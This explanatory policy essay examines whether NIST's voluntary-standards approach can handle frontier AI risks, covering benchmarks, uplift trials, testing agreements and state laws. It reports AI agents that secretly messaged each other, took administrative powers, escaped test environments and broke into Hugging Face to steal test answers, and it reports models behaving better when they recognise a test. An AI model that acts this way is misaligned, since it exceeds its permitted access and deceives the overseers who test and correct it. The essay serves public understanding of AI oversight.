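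The manager also needs a test. On 28 October 2026 Scale, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, published DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of using models in chemistry. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. DualChem was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It may prove a good test, but it is only a few weeks old, and no standards committee has debated it.

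The manager could turn to another draft, NIST AI 800-2, for advice on running a benchmark. NIST announced it in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, writing that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". It asked readers which practices in the draft were already established and which were still emerging. In 2013, by contrast, NIST could ask companies which standards they were using.

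The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The guidance builds on NIST's draft and explains how to choose an existing test, get the best performance out of a model and look for errors in the results. It doesn't cover how to build a new test or how to interpret the results. It also leaves out tests of a model's safeguards, of expert-level skill, of how a model tends to behave, and of how much it helps a person. The manager with the chemistry question needs most of these.

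No consensus standard sets the score at which a developer should hold a model back, and developers choose their own limits. The manager also cannot get an outside certificate. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. That is slightly overstated, because CAISI tests some models itself, though its tests are not certificates. It works with leading American developers, and NIST reports that in April 2026 it also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

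| What the manager needs | Device inventory, 2014 | Dangerous capabilities, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Something to look for | Physical devices and systems | Cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, with no agreed limits |
| A method | Several published standards | Drafts and early guidance, mostly on automated tests |
| A way to check the answer | Compare the list with the equipment on site | Blank for most real-world harms |
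| A target | The utility sets its own | The developer sets its own |
| An outside certificate | Available for ISO/IEC 27001, though not for the framework | Blank |

Organisations set their own targets in both cases, but checking the results is harder for AI. A utility that leaves a pump controller off its list can find the mistake by visiting the pump station, but a developer whose test misses a dangerous capability may not find out until someone uses it.

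### Measuring how much a model helps

On 24 November 2026 NIST asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), a draft about one of the missing methods. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term NIST has used in place of "AI" since the autumn. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains by using a model. It can matter more than a benchmark score, because a model that answers difficult chemistry questions may add little if the answers are already in textbooks and the hard part is the laboratory work.

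Comments are due by 22 February 2027, so the developer's manager cannot expect a final version this year. The usual way to measure uplift is an experiment in which some people have the model and others do not:

1. The researchers choose a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, since they cannot ask volunteers to make a nerve agent.
2. They assign volunteers at random to use either the model or ordinary sources, such as an internet search.
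3. They give both groups the same time and equipment, and score the results by the same rules.
4. The difference between the groups' success rates is the estimated uplift.

Small experiments of this kind give imprecise results. If 12 of 40 volunteers succeed with the model and eight of 40 others succeed without it, the estimated uplift is ten percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about nine points to a gain of about 29, so the model might be useless or a serious danger. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between four and 16 points. But the researchers would have to recruit and supervise 800 people, and the developer might have replaced the model before they finished.

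A larger group cannot fix a badly chosen task. The experiment may exaggerate the danger if the harmless substitute is easier than making the weapon, or understate it if the substitute leaves out a step where the model would have helped most. It is also hard to keep AI away from the comparison group, because search engines now often put an AI-written answer above their results. The choice of volunteers matters too, because a model might help a chemistry graduate much more than a beginner, or the other way round.

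Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who work on such trials and found methodological problems at every stage, from design onwards. They also describe emerging solutions, including a library of standard tasks, so that researchers can compare results across studies, and versioned records of the tools used in an evaluation. These records matter because a developer can update a model halfway through an experiment.

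In July the international network had referred evaluators to a RAND document on uplift studies, which RAND called "preliminary suggestions". For uplift, the manager's list of references therefore contains only a draft and these suggestions, whereas the water utility could use standards that committees had already approved.

Even a perfect experiment would not settle whether the manager should release the model, because someone would still have to decide how much uplift is acceptable. Better measurement can only inform that decision. A gain of ten points could be tolerable if few people would ever attempt the task and failure was likely at a later stage, but far too much if one success might kill thousands.

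### Why a score can mislead

Benchmarks are cheaper than experiments with volunteers, and a developer can run one on every version of a model. But a precise score may not measure what the developer cares about. NIST has written that AI evaluators often do not state precisely what they measured, much less whether the measurement is valid.

The international network's guidance describes several ways a score can be misleading. If a model trained on the benchmark's questions, its score will be too high. If every leading model answers nearly every question correctly, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. A model may also score badly because the evaluator used a poor prompt or left the model on its default settings. An attacker who tries hundreds of prompts could then get the model to do more than the official test suggested it could.

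The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. A computer can easily mark whether a model named the right chemical, but it may struggle to mark whether the model gave good advice about a reaction that keeps failing. That advice may be more useful to someone attempting a dangerous task. The network's guidance recommends checking a sample of the automatic marks against human judgement.

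Scores are also less exact than they look. A model that answers 160 of 200 questions correctly scores 80%, but its expected success rate on similar questions could be anywhere from roughly 74% to 86%. A rival that scores 84% may be no better. NIST AI 800-3 proposes statistical models for analysing such results and applies them to 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. In many cases they measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. This is progress, and close to NIST's traditional work, but better statistics cannot make a test of chemistry knowledge measure whether someone could make a weapon.

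Unlike a smoke alarm, a frontier model can also behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied covert actions such as lying or withholding information. Models took fewer of these actions when their written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated. When the researchers varied this awareness, the behaviour changed too, so awareness was at least part of the cause. A model that behaves well in a safety test may therefore behave worse in ordinary use, and more realistic tests will only partly solve the problem if models also get better at recognising tests.

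### How fast NIST can work

NIST wrote the Cybersecurity Framework in one year, but its zero trust guide took more than four and a half years from the call for vendors. Its guidance on AI misuse was still a draft more than two years after the first version. The international network, formed in November 2024, completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

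AI companies release models much faster than this. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. If NIST had started a one-year drafting process when Opus 4 came out, it would have finished about six months after the release of Opus 4.5.

This affects some parts of a framework more than others. A line such as "Dangerous capabilities are assessed before release" could stay in place for ten years, as the line about device inventories has with little change. The references beside it would go out of date much sooner, because a benchmark that distinguishes between this year's models may be too easy for next year's. NIST has tried several ways of keeping up.

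One approach is to write "zero drafts", which give a private standards body a text to start from. This could save a committee some months of work, particularly on documentation, where developers already have practices to describe. But much of the delay in standards work comes after a text exists, when members disagree about it. Such disagreements are likely to delay a zero draft on testing AI, because there is little evidence to settle them.

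NIST has also tried to standardise how organisations design tests, rather than the tests themselves. In August 2026 it published a draft of its TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own aims, using a set of testing events. The water utility could use it to design a test for its pump-failure model. A method like this should last longer than any particular benchmark. However, if two developers design their own tests, their results may not be comparable, as happened with companies' flexible Profiles in the Cybersecurity Framework.

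The third attempt is a testing platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST announced in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Developers do not see the data in advance, so they cannot train a model on the answers. NIST could also replace old questions without waiting for a committee to revise a standard, which makes the platform better suited to a fast-moving field than a printed test.

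PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST planned to run the program in four phases and to accept only a limited number of outside models and tasks in the first. Organisations and individuals may submit any model that works with the platform's interface. NIST warned against reading too much into early results, because they come from so few datasets. Participation is also voluntary, so a company that didn't want to publicise a dangerous model could choose not to submit it.

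### Whether NIST can keep a service running

NIST can leave a framework alone for years between revisions, but a testing platform always needs people to write new questions, run models and explain strange results. NIST already runs a cybersecurity service that needs constant upkeep, the National Vulnerability Database, and has recently struggled to keep it up to date.

The database lists known security flaws in software and hardware. NIST contractors add details to each entry, such as the flaw's severity and the products it affects, so that security staff can decide what to fix first. In February 2024 the contract for this work lapsed and processing almost stopped. NIST signed a new contract in May and publicly promised to clear the backlog by the end of September.

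Instead the backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). The inspectors calculated that NIST would have had to process about 6,200 flaws a month to keep its promise. NIST had never processed more than 5,000 in a month and had no strategic plan for the database. The inspectors estimated that even a fully trained team working on nothing else could have processed only about 5,300 a month.

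The delays also affected the most urgent entries. The inspectors looked at 226 flaws that attackers were known to be using and judged one weekday a reasonable time to process each. NIST took longer for 34% of them. Federal agencies have two weeks to fix such flaws, and a slow entry uses up part of that time.

NIST does not control how many flaws people report. The inspectors expected more than 60,000 in 2026, nearly ten times as many as a decade earlier. An AI testing platform could have a similar problem, because developers decide how often to release models. In 2025, NIST reduced its work on the database by no longer scoring flaws that someone else had already scored. Doing the same for AI would mean relying on developers' own test results, and the platform would lose much of its value as an independent check.

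The backlog began when a contract lapsed, a year before the recent staff losses at the laboratory that maintains the database. Those losses make it harder to take on another continuous service, and so would the administration's requested cut of about 14% in NIST's laboratory funding for 2027. If NIST protects its work on AI, the platform may survive at the expense of other measurement work.

The inspectors also tested the standard system that companies have used for years to score the severity of cybersecurity flaws. When several of their own evaluators scored the same flaws independently, the scores were consistent only 12% of the time. NIST replied that its analysts have several months of training and that it double-checks every score, so they probably agree more often than the inspectors' evaluators did. Still, if trained people can disagree about a software flaw when using a standard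 system, they will find it harder to agree on how dangerous an AI model is.

### What the old method could cover already

Some parts of AI safety, most clearly incident response, are close enough to ordinary cybersecurity for NIST to work as it did in 2013. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents act without permission during training or testing. An agent might, for example, escape a sealed test environment and contact an outside computer.

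NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) groups these practices under five headings (Prepare, Detect, Respond, Recover and Report) and refers to individual entries in version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework. Eight of the ten pieces of advice in the first practice, on technical controls, cite at least one such entry. For example, the advice to limit an agent's access to what its task requires corresponds to an existing entry on access permissions. A ninth piece cites NIST's guide to handling cybersecurity incidents. The tenth, which is to give agents clear instructions about the limits of their task, has no reference.

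The agencies could reuse so much because the remedies are familiar even when the cause is new. A company can cut off an agent's network connection much as it cuts off an intruder's. But the agencies left a common way of scoring the severity of AI incidents for future work, although they advise each developer to set up its own scoring. They also left for future work the question of how to use AI systems safely to attack and test critical systems.

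Protecting a model's weights is another good candidate. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission. Because weights are stored in files, a developer can encrypt them, restrict who can reach them and watch for large transfers out of its network. The new risk is that an AI agent running on the developer's own computers might copy them, so the October practices advise developers to restrict the channels it could use.

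Security researchers are also building a shared vocabulary of the kind NIST's staff had to put together from the responses in 2013. In November 2026 NIST (2026) published a draft set of terms for attacks on AI systems and defences against them, with particular attention to agents. NIST drew on a literature review and conversations with experts, and gave the public until 18 December to comment.

Documentation needs even less new science. A developer can record what data it used, which tests it ran and which problems it knows about, and a customer can see whether the document covers the expected subjects. Checking that the contents are true is harder, as it is with a Profile a water utility writes about itself.

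Supporters of the old method can also point out that other bodies built on NIST's 2014 cybersecurity framework, even though the field was far from complete and NIST had no good way to measure results. An AI framework limited to security, incidents and documentation could give those bodies a similar starting point, and NIST could publish it before researchers agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities.

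This is a good argument for starting with those subjects, but it does not apply to the capability tests. An inventory helps a utility even if nobody can measure how many attacks it prevents, whereas a test for dangerous capabilities is useful only if its result is roughly right. If the test misses a dangerous capability, the developer may release the model with more confidence than if it had not tested at all.

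## Few developers, guarded secrets and harm to others

Evaluators cannot use even a reliable test for dangerous capabilities without access to the model, and only a handful of companies have the most capable models. Those companies keep much about their models secret, and if a model causes a disaster, other people may suffer most of the harm. NIST faced milder versions of these problems in cybersecurity.

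### What 280 members can add

NIST needed many participants in 2013 because the knowledge it wanted was spread across thousands of organisations. A water utility, for example, knew things about its pumps that no bank or power company did. Frontier AI development is much more concentrated. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the American leaders, with Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also building advanced models. Five American companies have agreements with NIST to test their models. If all five belonged to the AI consortium, they would make up less than 2% of its roughly 280 members.

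The other members can do little about some of the most important questions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI lost control of AI agents it was testing for hacking skills. According to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, agents in separate test environments had been leaving each other messages since May. The messages seem to have started when researchers failed to give a model a file it needed. OpenAI learned that the agents had gained administrative powers only on 4 July, when their changes to an internal system caused an outage. It removed their message board, but they built another within days. They then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test.

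The evidence was in OpenAI's own records, including the agents' written reasoning, so banks, unions and universities could not have found it, even by attending NIST workshops.

Concentration also weakens NIST's bargaining position. When a vendor leaves a zero trust project, NIST can look for another that sells the same kind of product, but if OpenAI stopped cooperating, nobody else could supply OpenAI's unreleased models.

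Developers also lack some of the relevant information. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that risk increasingly comes from systems in which several models share data and use tools. The organisation that assembles such a system decides what the models can access, and the models' developers may never see the finished system. A hospital, for example, knows which patient records its AI agent can open and whether a nurse checks what the agent does with them.

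Outside researchers can also study models close to the frontier without anyone's permission, by downloading them. According to the Center for AI Safety, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability.

A wider membership would probably change what gets measured, too. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, predicts that the leading companies, if left to themselves, would measure whether AI can develop itself, how capable it is in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and how well people can control it. National security officials would also want to know whether a model can produce classified insights, and civil society groups would want to know whether it leaks personal information.

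The public also has a stake. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Public opinion is no guide to how to test a model, but it matters in deciding how much risk is acceptable. That is not an engineering question, and developers have no special authority to answer it.

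A large consortium is therefore well suited to discussing which harms to measure and learning how AI systems fail in use, but not to finding out what an unreleased model can do.

### Testing in private

For that, evaluators need the model before the public has it, and often a version without its usual safeguards. When a model refuses to plan a cyberattack, its safeguards have worked on that occasion, but evaluators still don't know what an attacker who got round them could achieve. Details like these would be hard to share with hundreds of organisations, some of them competitors, and the NCCoE's agreement rules out secrets altogether.

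NIST therefore signed agreements with individual developers. It announced the first two in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* and three more in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The table gives the terms NIST made public.

| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic and OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
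| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Models before release, with further assessment afterwards |
| Safeguards | Not mentioned | Developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Others involved | The UK's AI safety institute, on feedback to the companies | Evaluators from across the US government, including in classified settings |
| Intended result | Research on testing, and suggestions for making models safer | Research, voluntary improvements to products, and a better-informed government |

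NIST renegotiated the older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. A spokesperson confirmed that the agreements continued under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By May 2026 CAISI, NIST's testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

NIST has announced only the outlines of these agreements. It did not explain how early a company must hand over a model, how long testing lasts or what happens if testers find a serious danger. Nothing it announced would let NIST stop a release.

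The agreements, like the Cybersecurity Framework, depend on NIST having no power to punish. But evaluators from other agencies may now take part, so a company that shows NIST a dangerous model may also be showing it to agencies with more power. The 2014 protection for what companies tell NIST about critical infrastructure probably does not help an AI developer.

In 2026 the government began to disclose less about the testing. The Department of Commerce removed a section about the three new agreements from its website in May, and the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing. Gizmodo reported that CAISI would probably keep testing models internally.

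The ban was not complete. NIST has since listed evaluations of several Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and CAISI published a joint assessment of another, Kimi K3, with its British counterpart. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce Secretary that CAISI no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Still, a buyer can read the US government's findings on Kimi K3's hacking skills, but not its latest findings on the model's American rivals. A plausible reason for the difference is that Kimi K3 is free to download, so CAISI does not need its developer's cooperation.

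Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its findings where possible, arguing that this helps later researchers. The aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in supports his argument. After it became public, Anthropic searched its own records and found that several of its models had also broken into companies from supposedly sealed test environments. Meta then found a similar problem. If OpenAI had told only a government tester, in confidence, Anthropic and Meta might not have looked.

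### A framework that outsiders cannot read

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models and cybersecurity. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a law firm's summary, describe a process along these lines:

1. Agencies assess how good a model is at cyberattacks, using classified tests.
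2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before a broader release.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", chosen in collaboration with the government, before everyone else.

The order gives the main roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and the summary mentions no role for NIST. Gizmodo reported that some officials thought the order was assigning a new group to do work that CAISI already did.

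The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Officials went through it on 4 August with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" could not govern such an important technology. Democratic senators called for a public framework, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the text.

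A few details came out anyway. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that the framework excluded models anyone can download, but encouraged companies to share the models it did cover as close to release as possible. That would leave little time to fix anything the testers found. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the policy adviser Joseph Hoefer said that a framework built on voluntary cooperation was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. About a week after the August meeting, WIRED reported that the White House planned to include downloadable models once they reached the frontier.

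The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026). The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the test questions would spoil the tests, and a detailed account of what the tests miss would help attackers. De Mooy accepts this but points out that the government has long published how strong a product's encryption must be for export rules to apply, while keeping its ways of assessing products classified. It could do the same for AI by announcing which abilities trigger a review, how long the review can last and how a company can appeal. It could also publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed and what it decided.

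Without that information, a small developer that did not attend the August meeting cannot tell whether its next model will need a review. De Mooy reports that about 100 organisations had early access to models under the informal process that came before the framework, and that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. Researchers also cannot look for mistakes in the tests. They were able to do so with Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published it. When NIST drafted the Cybersecurity Framework, a company that attended no meetings could still read each draft and send in an objection.

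### Who pays when something goes wrong

Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1%. An incident would do $1 billion of damage in total. The safeguard prevents an average of $10 million of damage a year, twice its cost, so society is better off if someone buys it.

Whether a company buys it may depend on how much of the damage the company itself would bear. The following figures are invented to illustrate this.

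| | Water utility | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the safeguard | $5 million | $5 million |
| Average damage prevented each year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Share of the damage the organisation would bear | 60% | 10% |
| Average yearly saving for the organisation | $6 million | $1 million |
| Worth buying on cost alone? | Yes | No |

The utility has to repair its own pumps and compensate its own customers, so it saves $1 million a year by buying the safeguard. The developer would lose $4 million by buying it, because most of the savings go to strangers. Economists use the term "externality" for harm that a decision causes to people who had no part in it. The developer in the table may fully understand the danger and still have no financial reason to prevent it.

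Voluntary guidance can help in limited ways. If developers shared a design for a sealed test environment and the cost fell below $1 million, even this developer would save money by using it. A published standard might also help victims in court, which would raise the developer's share of the damage. But the guidance cannot make the developer pay for the rest of the damage.

Lawsuits have limits too, since no company can pay for more damage than it is worth. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its draft prospectus. Compensation could not make up for harm on that scale.

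Cyberattacks also harm people outside the company attacked. The fuel shortages after the Colonial Pipeline attack hit drivers who had no contract with the company. In the example, a utility that bore only 40% of the damage would save only $4 million from the safeguard and would not buy it either. The two fields therefore differ only in degree.

AI developers also face some consequences that the table leaves out. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI slowed its research, tightened its security and delayed a new model, and members of Congress demanded explanations. Such consequences give developers a reason to be careful, but they mostly come after the harm. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

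### Where the pressure comes from

The federal government has used both voluntary and compulsory measures. On 12 June 2026, ten days after signing an order that ruled out mandatory licensing, the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, but in practice the public lost access to the models for 19 days. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that a warning from Amazon about a way round the model's safeguards apparently prompted the action. It called the decision arbitrary because the government had not based it on formal tests or an agreed threshold.

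The Center for American Progress believes OpenAI noticed what had happened to its competitor. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it waited until July to release the model fully. A company can refuse such a request, but after June it had reason to wonder what would happen if it did.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September, relies on promises. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train frontier models should have four layers of control:

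- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a board committee that oversees the work and makes sure problems get fixed

The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also gives the auditor no criteria to audit against, because it calls for controls that work but leaves the companies to meet and agree on standards and best practices. NIST would once have been the obvious choice to convene those meetings.

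Some of the companies want a permanent body to do this work. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one that would test the most powerful systems before release and be funded mostly by industry. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers police themselves under federal supervision. The administration was considering a similar idea that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). By mid-September, OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google to create such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

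The small number of developers is a problem here too. FINRA has thousands of members and a board with public-interest directors, which Nguyen credits for its legitimacy. An AI body might start with six members. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, has already accused the leading laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Nguyen would add companies that use AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups, and let them complain publicly or go to a government overseer when the body rejected their advice. NIST's consortium has a wide membership, but members who disagree with NIST have no such right to escalate.

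State law is the strongest backstop for now. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law that takes effect the same day will also require annual independent audits from 2028, making it the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

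| Source of pressure | What it can do to a developer | Standards it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order and framework | Nothing directly, though officials have also used export controls | Classified government tests |
| September 2026 accord | Embarrass a company that breaks its promise | None yet; the companies are to write them |
| Proposed self-regulatory body | Depends on whether membership becomes compulsory | Its own |
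| State laws | Fine it, and make its safety plans public | Mainly the developer's own framework |

California's SB 53 comes closest to using the kind of standards NIST writes. It requires a developer to describe how its framework incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. A developer could cite NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, or NIST's draft guidance on testing once it is finished. But the law does not name a test that a model must pass.

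A stock exchange may also add pressure. The Long-Term Stock Exchange has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve rules that would require companies to have their AI risk policies and safeguards independently examined each year and to report on them publicly, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). A company that disliked the rules could presumably list its shares elsewhere.

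### Whether voluntary standards are enough

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the government already has what it needs. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test their models since 2024, and other leading companies later agreed to do the same. These companies could promise to share any model with new kinds of ability a few weeks before release, which would give officials time to respond without a new law. The institute's deeper worry is that any point at which the government can block a model will eventually become a political tool for whoever holds power.

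Recent events support part of this case. Companies voluntarily submitted to dozens of evaluations, and the export controls showed how suddenly an administration can take a product away. But officials imposed those controls using discretion they already had. The Center for American Progress, which also fears political abuse, draws the opposite conclusion and wants Congress to write the power into law. Under its proposal, a president could temporarily restrict a dangerous model but would have to disclose the action and defend it in court, and Congress might be able to override it.

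Writing the rules down is the better answer to the fear of abuse. Without written rules, the government still intervened in June, and Anthropic's customers had no published standard by which to judge the decision. According to an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress.

Others object mainly that the measures are voluntary. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the June order created much of the structure a workable system needs but should have made it mandatory. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the September accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, draws on the history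 of financial regulation to argue that industry bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

The people who signed or promoted the accord disagree about it too. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

The externality argument supports binding rules, since voluntary guidance does not change who pays for a disaster. By the same argument, the present laws are modest. In the example, the safeguard would cost the developer $4 million more than it would save the developer, so a $1 million fine for going without it would be too small to justify buying it, even if the developer were certain to be fined.

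Binding rules also have a weakness, because legislators cannot require a model to pass a test that nobody has validated. The state laws largely avoid this problem by making developers publish their plans and report incidents, which they can do now. The Illinois audits will be harder because, from 2028, auditors will need criteria for deciding whether a developer's precautions are good enough. If neither NIST nor a standards body has produced any by then, auditors may only be able to check whether the developer kept its own promises.
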